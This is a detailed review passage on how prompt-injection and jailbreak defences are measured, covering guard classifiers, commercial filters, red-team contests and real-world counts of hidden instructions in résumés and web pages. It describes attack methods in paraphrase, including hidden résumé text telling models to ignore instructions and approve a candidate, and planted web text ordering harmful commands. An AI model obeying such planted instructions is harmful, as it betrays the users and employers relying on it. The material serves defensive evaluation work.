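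The InjecGuard paper tests its own classifier, later renamed PIGuard, and eight existing systems on NotInject and on attacks and harmless texts from other public sets. It reports the share of harmless texts that each system let through, which the table below converts into false positive rates.

| System | Attacks caught | False positives, other harmless texts | False positives, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
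| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-2-chat | 31.1% | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The three systems that caught the most attacks also flagged nearly all of NotInject and about two-thirds or more of the other harmless texts. Because NotInject contains no attacks, a filter that passes everything would get a perfect score on it. The 50 per cent that guessing would give, which Li and Liu use for comparison, is therefore not a useful benchmark. Llama Guard 3 got a nearly perfect score on NotInject but missed more than 70 per cent of attacks.

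Li and Liu trained PIGuard on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 per cent, and the detection rate rose from 76.0 to 77.4 per cent.

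Results on NotInject may overstate how well this method works, because the same model wrote both the test texts and the extra training texts, and Li and Liu refer to the same prompt for both. Shire and Kim's experiments suggest that the source of the test texts matters. They too added harmless texts with attack-like features to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on the 600 difficult prompts they had written themselves to fixed guidelines, but the false positive rate stayed far above their target of 10 per cent on the other 872, which came from public sources.

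Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for three kinds of classifier, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or more with a false positive rate of 10 per cent or less on the prompts from public sources. The lowest average false positive rate they could reach at that F1 was 22.6 per cent. These prompts are all about security and similar subjects, so a kitchen shop would see far fewer false alarms, though a help desk for programmers might not. The obvious next step is to train on texts from the same public sources, which Shire and Kim did not test.

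The size of PIGuard's lead depends on the comparison. The preprint reports a 30.8 per cent improvement over the best existing open-source model, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports 30.4 per cent. The preprint's figure is a relative gain. PIGuard averaged 83.5 per cent across three accuracy scores, compared with 63.8 per cent for the open-source model, a difference of about 20 percentage points. PIGuard led Lakera Guard, a commercial product, by only about 6 points, and GPT-4o did slightly better than PIGuard. But GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds per text, while PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds, which matters a great deal for a filter that has to check every message.

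### Three commercial platforms

Developers who use a model through a cloud platform usually get filters with it. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters on three such platforms, which it leaves unnamed, in tests completed before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has some interest in showing that built-in filters are not enough.

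The researchers switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same language model throughout. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including general questions, mathematics, image descriptions and requests to review code. They also sent 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark, choosing ones that human judges had confirmed as successful.

| Platform | Jailbreaks caught by input filter | False alarms by input filter | Code-review requests among the false alarms |
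|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 25 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised 125 more false alarms. The test reports results only for the strictest setting, which most developers would not choose, so false positive rates may be much lower in ordinary use.

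Requests for code review were the only harmless prompts that all three platforms flagged. One was a long but innocent Python program for drawing charts. Unit 42 suggests that the filters mistake certain keywords or formats in code for an exploit. But Platform 3's largest group of false alarms was 95 mathematics questions, which are harder to explain this way. Unit 42 doesn't say how many prompts of each type it sent, so its results can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for code review. A developer building a coding assistant would need to measure that rate.

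The platforms' output filters caught at most two harmful replies each. These low counts are weak evidence of the filters' quality, because the model itself often refused the jailbreaks that the input filter had missed, which left the output filter nothing to block. Because of these refusals, not all of Platform 1's 58 misses led to harmful replies.

### Five detectors on the same prompt injections

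*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines whether altered attacks get past guard classifiers. As a baseline, the researchers first sent the attacks unaltered. The five detectors they tested on prompt injections gave very different results.

| Detector | Unaltered injections caught |
|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 38.31% |
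| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 58.92% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 84.15% |
| Vijil | 99.08% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.85% |

Hackett and colleagues report removing the jailbreaks from 650 attacks, which left 476 injections. Their baseline still seems to include the jailbreaks, because its percentages in the table only correspond to whole numbers of prompts if the total is 650. The lowest is 249 of 650 and the highest is 649. The later results fit a total of 476.

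Automated word substitution got many injections past some detectors and very few past others. Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector labels the altered text harmless, so the success rate should be compared with the share of unaltered attacks that the detector missed. Azure Prompt Shield missed about 41 per cent of the unaltered attacks. If it missed 60 per cent of the altered versions, the alterations would have added about 19 percentage points. Prompt Guard missed almost no unaltered attacks, so nearly all the successes against it would be due to the alterations.

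Hackett and colleagues checked for themselves whether the altered prompts still worked, but they call for more rigorous measurement of how the alterations affect what the prompts do. Four of the five researchers, including chief executive Peter Garraghan, work for Mindgard, a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Garraghan argues that researchers should test filters inside real applications and against motivated attackers, as well as on general benchmarks.

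The study included no harmless texts, so it does not show how often the filters would flag harmless messages. Prompt Guard caught 99.85 per cent of Hackett and colleagues' attacks, but it also flagged 73.2 per cent of Li and Liu's ordinary harmless texts, so it would be of little use to the kitchen shop at that setting. Meta's later version, Prompt Guard 2, seems to flag fewer harmless texts but miss more attacks. In Fomin's tests, it flagged only 0.4 per cent of harmless texts, but it caught 48.5 per cent of jailbreaks and 37.3 per cent of indirect injections.

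The share of attacks that ProtectAI v2 caught varied widely with the choice of attacks. It caught 84.15 per cent of those in Hackett and colleagues' baseline, 48.6 per cent in Li and Liu's set and 8 per cent of the indirect injections in Fomin's. Overlap with the training data may explain part of the gap. Hackett and colleagues took their injections from a public collection that Li and Liu used to train PIGuard, and other developers may well have used it too. According to Li and Liu, ProtectAI has not released its training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

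### When attacks are rare

In many test sets, about half the texts are attacks. In an application's real traffic, attacks may be one message in a thousand or fewer, so a flagged message is more likely to be harmless than it would be in the test set.

Suppose a large retailer's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1 per cent are attacks. That makes 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless messages. A filter with a detection rate of 90 per cent catches 900 attacks and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,990 harmless messages. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8 per cent. In general, if p is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

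precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent leaves about 500 false alarms and raises precision to about 64 per cent. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent instead would catch the other 100 attacks but increase precision only from about 8 to 9 per cent. Shire and Kim cite Dennis Jacob and colleagues, who argue for this reason that a detector needs a very low false positive rate to be deployable.

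The next table applies Unit 42's rates to the same million messages, on the assumption that the retailer's messages resemble Unit 42's prompts.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 528 | 472 | 999 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 911 | 89 | 5,994 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 927 | 73 | 130,869 | 0.7% |

If the retailer blocks every flagged message, Platform 3 turns away about one honest customer in eight. If staff review the flags instead, they have to read more than 130,000 messages to find 927 attacks. Platform 1 flags far fewer harmless messages but misses nearly half the attacks. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack can do and whether the attacker can try again.

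F1 hides this problem because it depends on the share of attacks in the test set. The filter with 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives has an F1 of 0.94 when half the texts are attacks, but only 0.15 when one in a thousand is. Developers should therefore look for the two error rates and use them to work out the precision for their own traffic.

Most test sets are also too small to measure a very low false positive rate. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05 per cent, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, and NotInject has only 339. Unit 42 used 1,000 and saw one false alarm from Platform 1, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.56 per cent. At that rate, only about 9 per cent of the platform's flags would be right, rather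 than 35 per cent. A developer can easily collect harmless messages, since they make up nearly all of an application's traffic, but someone has to check for the few attacks among them.

### Two filters in series

A developer might add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Call the filters A and B, and suppose each catches 90 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, B would catch 90 of the 100 attacks that A misses, and only 10 of the 1,000 would get past both. But both filters may struggle with the same attacks, such as politely worded instructions. The chance that both miss an attack is

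P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If B misses 60 of the 100 attacks that A misses, 60 attacks get through, six times as many as the simple calculation predicts. If B misses all 100, it catches nothing that A missed, even though its detection rate is still 90 per cent.

In Munirathinam's tests, the alignment detector caught 13 of the 59 deepset attacks that the rules had missed, 2 of 22 on LLMail-Inject, and none of 132 on AgentHarm. In the synthetic documents, the rules missed six attacks. The alignment detector and the style detector each caught all six, so using both worked no better than using either one.

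Filters built for different purposes may combine better. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4 per cent of openly harmful requests but only 15.2 per cent of attempts to extract hidden information. Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7 per cent of the harmful requests and every extraction attempt. Together they would catch at least 97.4 per cent of the harmful requests and every extraction attempt. They would do worse on indirect injections, of which Llama Guard caught 27.4 per cent and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3 per cent. The pair would catch 64.7 per cent of these if the two filters never caught the same attack, but only 37.3 per cent if Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack that Llama Guard did.

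A second filter can also add false alarms. If either filter can block a message and each has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the retailer gets between 9,990 and 19,980 false alarms, depending on how often the filters flag the same harmless messages. The developer could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, this would catch 810 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so 89 per cent of the blocked messages would be attacks. But if both filters react to the word "ignore", they will both flag the message from the customer whose kettle has turned up, and requiring both flags won't prevent that false alarm.

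A developer can measure what filter B adds to filter A by running both on the same test set and recording their answers to each text. These records show the share of A's misses that B catches and the number of false alarms that B adds. The developer can't work out either figure from the detection and false positive rates that the two filters' makers publish separately.

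## Red-team exercises and competitions: filters against attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures the share of known attacks that a filter misses. In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to get past the filter, see what happens and try again. The tester then checks whether any attempt succeeds before the attackers run out of time, money or accounts. A filter that misses few known attacks can still do badly in such an exercise, because an attacker needs only one success, even after 299 failures.

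### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt to get an improper refund from the kitchen shop's assistant has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300. A filter that halves p to 0.5 per cent lowers the last figure only to 78 per cent.

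The same arithmetic limits what a short test can show. If 250 attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 more attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. A guard classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so resending it 300 times doesn't improve the attacker's chances. Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts and the other nine never do, the average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but after 300 attempts each, only about 10 per cent of the attackers have succeeded. But attackers also learn from their failures, so the 300th attempt may have a much better chance than the first.

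### Microsoft's email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Microsoft researchers and others ran between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose AI assistant would read them. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and contents. In two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. The test set of the same name, on which prompt-shield's rules did so well, comes from this contest.

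In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (0.8 per cent) met every condition, but the share of teams that eventually succeeded was far higher. The table compares three detectors and a combination of defences. The text classifier is a Microsoft product. TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal activity after the model reads the emails, and the judge is a general language model instructed to detect injections.

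| Defence | Recorded attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged | Teams that got through | Average failed attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 4.0% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judge | 99.4% | 5.0% | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 99.8% | 10.0% | 16.6% | – |

The first column comes from replaying the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant send an email. The organisers chose new alarm thresholds for part of this replay, so the settings aren't exactly the same across columns. The harmless emails are 1,000 real office messages. The team figures are for the most complex task, in which teams had to make an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini leak a number from another email. The last column averages over all tasks and includes only teams that succeeded, so it understates the effort an attacker should expect.

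The judge caught 99.4 per cent of the recorded attacks, but nearly a third of the teams that attacked it got past it. Participants had written many of the recorded attacks for other defences, and a team needed only one successful attack. The combination was even harder to beat, but it flagged a tenth of the harmless emails. At that rate, the kitchen shop would flag about 1,000 harmless messages a week.

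The contest also gives some evidence about whether attempts were independent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of failures before success would roughly equal the average. For the text classifier, the average was 89 and the standard deviation was 426. Some of that spread comes from pooling tasks of different difficulty, but a few teams evidently needed far more attempts than most.

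Getting past a detector often made an attack less effective. The assistant called its email tool in response to 19 per cent of the submissions that a defence flagged, but only 4 per cent of those that no defence flagged. The gap arose partly because participants sometimes sent harmless emails to probe a detector, and some tasks had no detector. Even so, the defences stopped 88 per cent of the submissions that would otherwise have achieved the full goal (about 21,400 of 24,400), although they flagged only about half of all submissions.

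The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. They changed the classifier, the judge's instructions and several other parts at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The attacks also became harder. The first-phase text classifier caught only 42.5 per cent of the second-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, so a developer relying on its first-phase score would have overestimated the filter.

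### Lakera's password game

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online game by Lakera, a company that sells a prompt filter. In each level, the player has to get a language model to reveal a password. Success is easy to verify because the player must type in the password to move on.

In a version of the game run in autumn 2024, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics. The middle levels protected the password with a check for particular words, a judge model or a longer set of instructions, and the final level combined all three. Of the players who reached that level, 2.9 per cent beat it in the general chatbot, 6.3 per cent in the summariser and 6.4 per cent in the topic chatbot.

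These figures are lower than the 16.6 per cent of teams that beat the combined defences in Microsoft's contest, but the Gandalf defences were not necessarily stronger. Gandalf players averaged fewer than eight prompts per level before winning or giving up, whereas successful teams in Microsoft's contest often made hundreds of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time.

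Players solved fewer levels on average in the two narrower applications, which suggests that restricting what an assistant does makes it easier to defend. Results on the final level seem to show the opposite, but players had to beat every earlier level to reach it, so those who reached it in the narrower applications were probably more skilled.

The study also found that the longer instructions made the model's answers to ordinary requests shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. A false positive rate would not measure this effect. A customer who asks how to descale a kettle might get a less useful answer without anything appearing in the filter's records.

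### Limiting the number of attempts

A developer can limit how many attempts an attacker gets as well as the chance that each one succeeds. A rate limit mainly slows the attacker. If the shop allows 20 messages a day, 300 attempts take 15 days. Closing an account after several flagged messages caps the number of attempts, at least from that account.

Suppose the shop's filter flags 90 per cent of attempts, another 9 per cent get past it without causing a refund, and 1 per cent succeed. The shop closes an account at the third flag. The 9 per cent don't affect whether a flag or a refund comes next, so the chance that it is a flag is 0.90 / 0.91. The attacker therefore gets a refund before losing the account with probability

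1 − (0.90 / 0.91)^3 ≈ 0.033

The closure rule cuts an attacker's chance of success from 95 per cent, with 300 unrestricted attempts, to about 3 per cent. But an attacker who can open 90 accounts again has a 95 per cent chance. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the shop checks who opens an account, for example by requiring a past order.

Pfister and colleagues tested a similar rule on recorded sessions from the game. Ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that the combined defences had otherwise missed. But the players didn't know about the rule, and someone who did might send fewer risky prompts or start a new session. The rule also cut off honest users more often. The researchers had no real conversations to measure this, so they made up sessions from harmless requests they had written to be difficult for the filters.

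Honest customers' flags are not independent either. If they were, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would give a customer who sends 20 messages only about a 0.1 per cent chance of three flags. But a customer whose problem involves a word that triggers the filter could get three flags in a row.

Closing accounts is much less effective against instructions planted in the manufacturer's kettle page. The person who wrote them has no account with the shop, and any flags would count against the customer who asked about the kettle. The attacker may also have tested the instructions on another copy of the model, where the shop's limits don't apply. The shop should block the page instead of the customer and limit what the refund tool can do.

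### Automated attackers

Human contests are slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a system, so developers also use programs that search for successful attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for its Gemini models. The program planted instructions in an email or calendar entry, and an attack succeeded if the model used a tool to send out private information, such as the user's passport number. The researchers report the share of new conversations in which the best planted text worked. This measures how widely one attack works, not the share of all attempts that succeed.

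Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that worked against earlier versions. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let three search programs adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5. The most successful program's best attack worked in 53.6 per cent of email conversations and 94.6 per cent of calendar conversations, compared with 99.8 and 100 per cent for Gemini 2.0. The weakest program's success rate in the calendar test fell from 98.6 per cent to zero. The training helped, but a developer who ran only the fixed set or the weakest program would have thought the model much safer than it was.

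Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information lowered the attacks' success rate from 94.6 per cent to 6.2 per cent. But such a broad warning may also stop the assistant from carrying out an honest user's request, such as sending a customer's address to a courier. Other defences did worse. One filter flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts. Attacks that the program had developed without this filter still succeeded against it more than 90 per cent of the time.

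An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In 8 of 24 comparisons on Gemini 2.0, attacks that the programs had developed against the undefended model succeeded more often than attacks adapted to the defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give a search program confusing feedback without stopping the best attacks. A tester should therefore try both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

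Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, against a program that made ten attempts per round to extract the secrets. After 250 attempts, only the undefended model had failed completely. The researchers then continued each test until a reply revealed all three secrets or came close, or until 5,000 attempts had failed.

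The input filter, which combined regular expressions with a language-model classifier, was the first defence to fail, at round 39. A tester who stopped after 250 attempts would have missed this failure, which came within the next 140. The defences that relied on instructions to the model failed between rounds 49 and 277 when used one at a time. The researchers appear to have run each of these tests only once, so a second run might give a different order.

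Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, a scoring program found no secrets in 5,000 replies, but it found other parts of the model's instructions in 23 of them. The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from those instructions. The scoring program also looked for exact pieces of that text, so a reply that disguised a secret could have passed the filter and still counted as safe, a weakness that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. A leak rate of zero was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who can decode a disguised reply. The paper gives the total for this part as 15,000 attacks, although its six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its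 product.

The results support keeping secrets out of prompts, since a model can't reveal a password it never received. Munirathinam also cites a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against twelve published defences.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The strongest results for a defence come from Anthropic, which tested classifiers designed to block jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples of each kind, which the researchers use to train one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. The second classifier checks each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway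 through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody succeeded in more than an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts. One report seemed to show a success, but a software error had let part of a reply through after the classifier flagged it. Testing the classifier on its own would have missed this error.

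The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

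*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further human testing of this design and three successors. A jailbreak counts as high-risk in the paper if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
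| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. They succeeded partly because the output classifier checked replies without the questions, so it could miss a harmful reply whose meaning depended on the question. Checking both together addressed this. Two methods of getting past the older classifiers also left the attacker with a less capable model, lowering its score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent.

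The production version reduces computation by using a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. This classifier sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier and lets the rest continue.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. This is impressive, but one success in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank the systems reliably. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the 0.019 measured for the older design. The systems are also hard to compare because they protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

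Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger than it is, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. The added computation fell by much more. If the older design added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the production version adds less than 1 per cent.

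### Are the contests realistic?

An ordinary application may be in less danger than contest results suggest. Microsoft's participants could win money, knew which defence they faced and lost nothing when an attempt failed. After each attempt they learned whether their email had reached the assistant, avoided detection and triggered the tool. Someone trying to cheat the kitchen shop might see only a polite refusal, and might lose their account. The share of teams that beat the text classifier, 60 per cent, is therefore not an estimate of the share of real attackers who would.

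Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that a security test should cover motivated and knowledgeable attackers, and that descriptions of common defences are public anyway. They withheld the assistant's instructions, its replies and the exact name of the email tool. Shi and colleagues similarly assume no rate limits or monitoring, so that their results apply wherever a developer uses the model. They also tested the model without the extra protections in Google's products, and acknowledge that these would affect the success rate.

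A determined attacker may have many of the contestants' advantages, such as weeks to spend on a valuable target, a program to generate attempts and a practice copy that gives feedback. Shi and colleagues put the cost of developing a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. Contests can also understate the danger, because entrants stop when they get bored or the prize no longer seems worth the effort. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of work.

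Whether an attacker would make that effort depends on what success is worth. Writing five hundred attempts by hand, at a minute each, takes more than eight hours, which is a poor return for one £40 kettle. Eight hours is a small effort if the same message works on every order or the attacker can sell it to others. Records of real misuse can help a developer judge how often attackers put in that much work.

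Contest organisers could make their results more useful by reporting the share of attackers who succeed within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with and without account closures. A shop that closes accounts after three flags could then use the figures for small numbers of attempts, and a bank whose attackers might try for months could use those for large numbers.

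## Records from deployed systems: what misuse looks like

Contests show what people can do to a filter when organisers invite attacks and pay for successful ones. Researchers need records from systems in ordinary use to learn what people do without that invitation. Most of the misuse in these records is much simpler than the attacks in contests, though simple misuse is also the easiest to find.

Each kind of record leaves something out. Logs of real conversations include failures as well as successes, but they are private, so outsiders seldom see them. Collections of jailbreaks from public forums show which prompts people share, but not how many people use them or whether they still work. Scanning a known number of documents or web pages can show how many planted instructions they contain, but not whether any model followed them. A provider's threat report can cover a group of users' activity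 over months, but the provider picks the cases. Incident disclosures describe single events, such as the prompt injections against Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023 or researchers' attempts to influence peer review with prompt injections in 2025.

### Hidden text in résumés

Many real job applicants have hidden instructions in their résumés, like the applicant in David C's example. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, September 2025) includes 13 snippets from real résumés on the job site Indeed, all hidden in tiny white text. Eleven told the model to ignore or disregard what it had read before, and the other two told any AI reading the résumé to approve the candidate. None used altered spelling or unusual synonyms, so a pattern-based screen would have had a good chance of catching them.

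*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of affected résumés, which Akdemir and Levy do not. It covers 196,682 résumés that the recruitment company hireEZ collected between July 2019 and December 2025. The main detector applies rules to find text that a person could hardly see because it is tiny or nearly the same colour as the page. A language model then judges whether the hidden text is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. This detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent.

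The researchers also built a slower detector that compares an image of each page with the text a program extracts from it. They ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
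| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. But it also raised false alarms. They estimate that 86.1 per cent of its flags were correct, which would leave about 1,750 real cases among the 2,030, or 0.9 per cent of all the résumés. The check for missed cases found none in 100, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as 3 per cent, which would mean about 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151.

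The figure also depends on what counts as prompt injection. More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, but no instructions. Hidden keywords misrepresent the candidate and can fool an ordinary keyword search as well as a language model. Applicants were already using them in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés. By the paper's percentages, only about 140 of the résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

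The paper's data show a peak followed by a fall, although according to its abstract the problem has grown noticeably over the past one to two years. In the dataset with the longer history, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the estimated number of flagged résumés still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

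Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation, and all three did badly. PromptGuard caught five and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés in total, so it did no better than flagging them at random. The comparison is a little unfair to PromptGuard and PromptArmor, which look for instructions. If about ten of the 100 contained instructions, PromptArmor's seven could be most of them. The test also used only cases that both of the researchers' own detectors had caught, so it could not show what those detectors miss.

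Comparing what a person sees with what the program extracts reveals hidden text, whether it is an instruction or a keyword. The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. An employer could also have the model read only an image of the page, which would keep out most hidden text but could introduce reading errors.

Neither study shows whether the real résumés helped anyone get an interview. Akdemir and Levy did test ten texts they had prepared with Google's Gemini model, inserting each one three times into real résumés. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of job requirements for which the model found no evidence. The text most like the real snippets, a plain order to ignore instructions and praise the candidate, succeeded in 20 of 120 combinations of model and settings. A false story that the company's chief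 executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 56 of the 120. Testing only the most effective text would therefore have exaggerated the danger from what applicants were actually writing.

The model and its instructions mattered even more. Across all ten texts and every setting, attacks succeeded in 52.1 per cent of tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but only 0.8 per cent on o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The best defence marked the résumé as untrusted and surrounded it with warnings that it contained an attack. This cut the average success rate across the five models to 4 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for most setups without a warning.

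### Instructions planted on web pages

The shop's assistant reads the manufacturer's kettle page, so the shop wants to know how often web pages contain planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched October 2025 pages from 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

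These pages are rare, but assistants may encounter them more often than chance would predict, because assistants open the pages that their users' questions lead to and an attacker can plant text where it is likely to be read. The count also depends heavily on whether it covers pages or sites. The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 sites, and one template, which tells the model to write a story, accounts for 1,463 pages on two sites.

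Khodayari and colleagues found more examples through two search engines for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted the instructions by purpose. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
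| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Many of these instructions seem to be attempts by website owners to keep automated visitors away. In Common Crawl, the sites' own operators had planted about 81 per cent of them, and fewer than 2 per cent were in comments or other user posts. The shop therefore has less to fear from a typical planted instruction than the total suggests, though rare ones may matter more, such as the 157 instructions to run a harmful command (deleting a database, for example).

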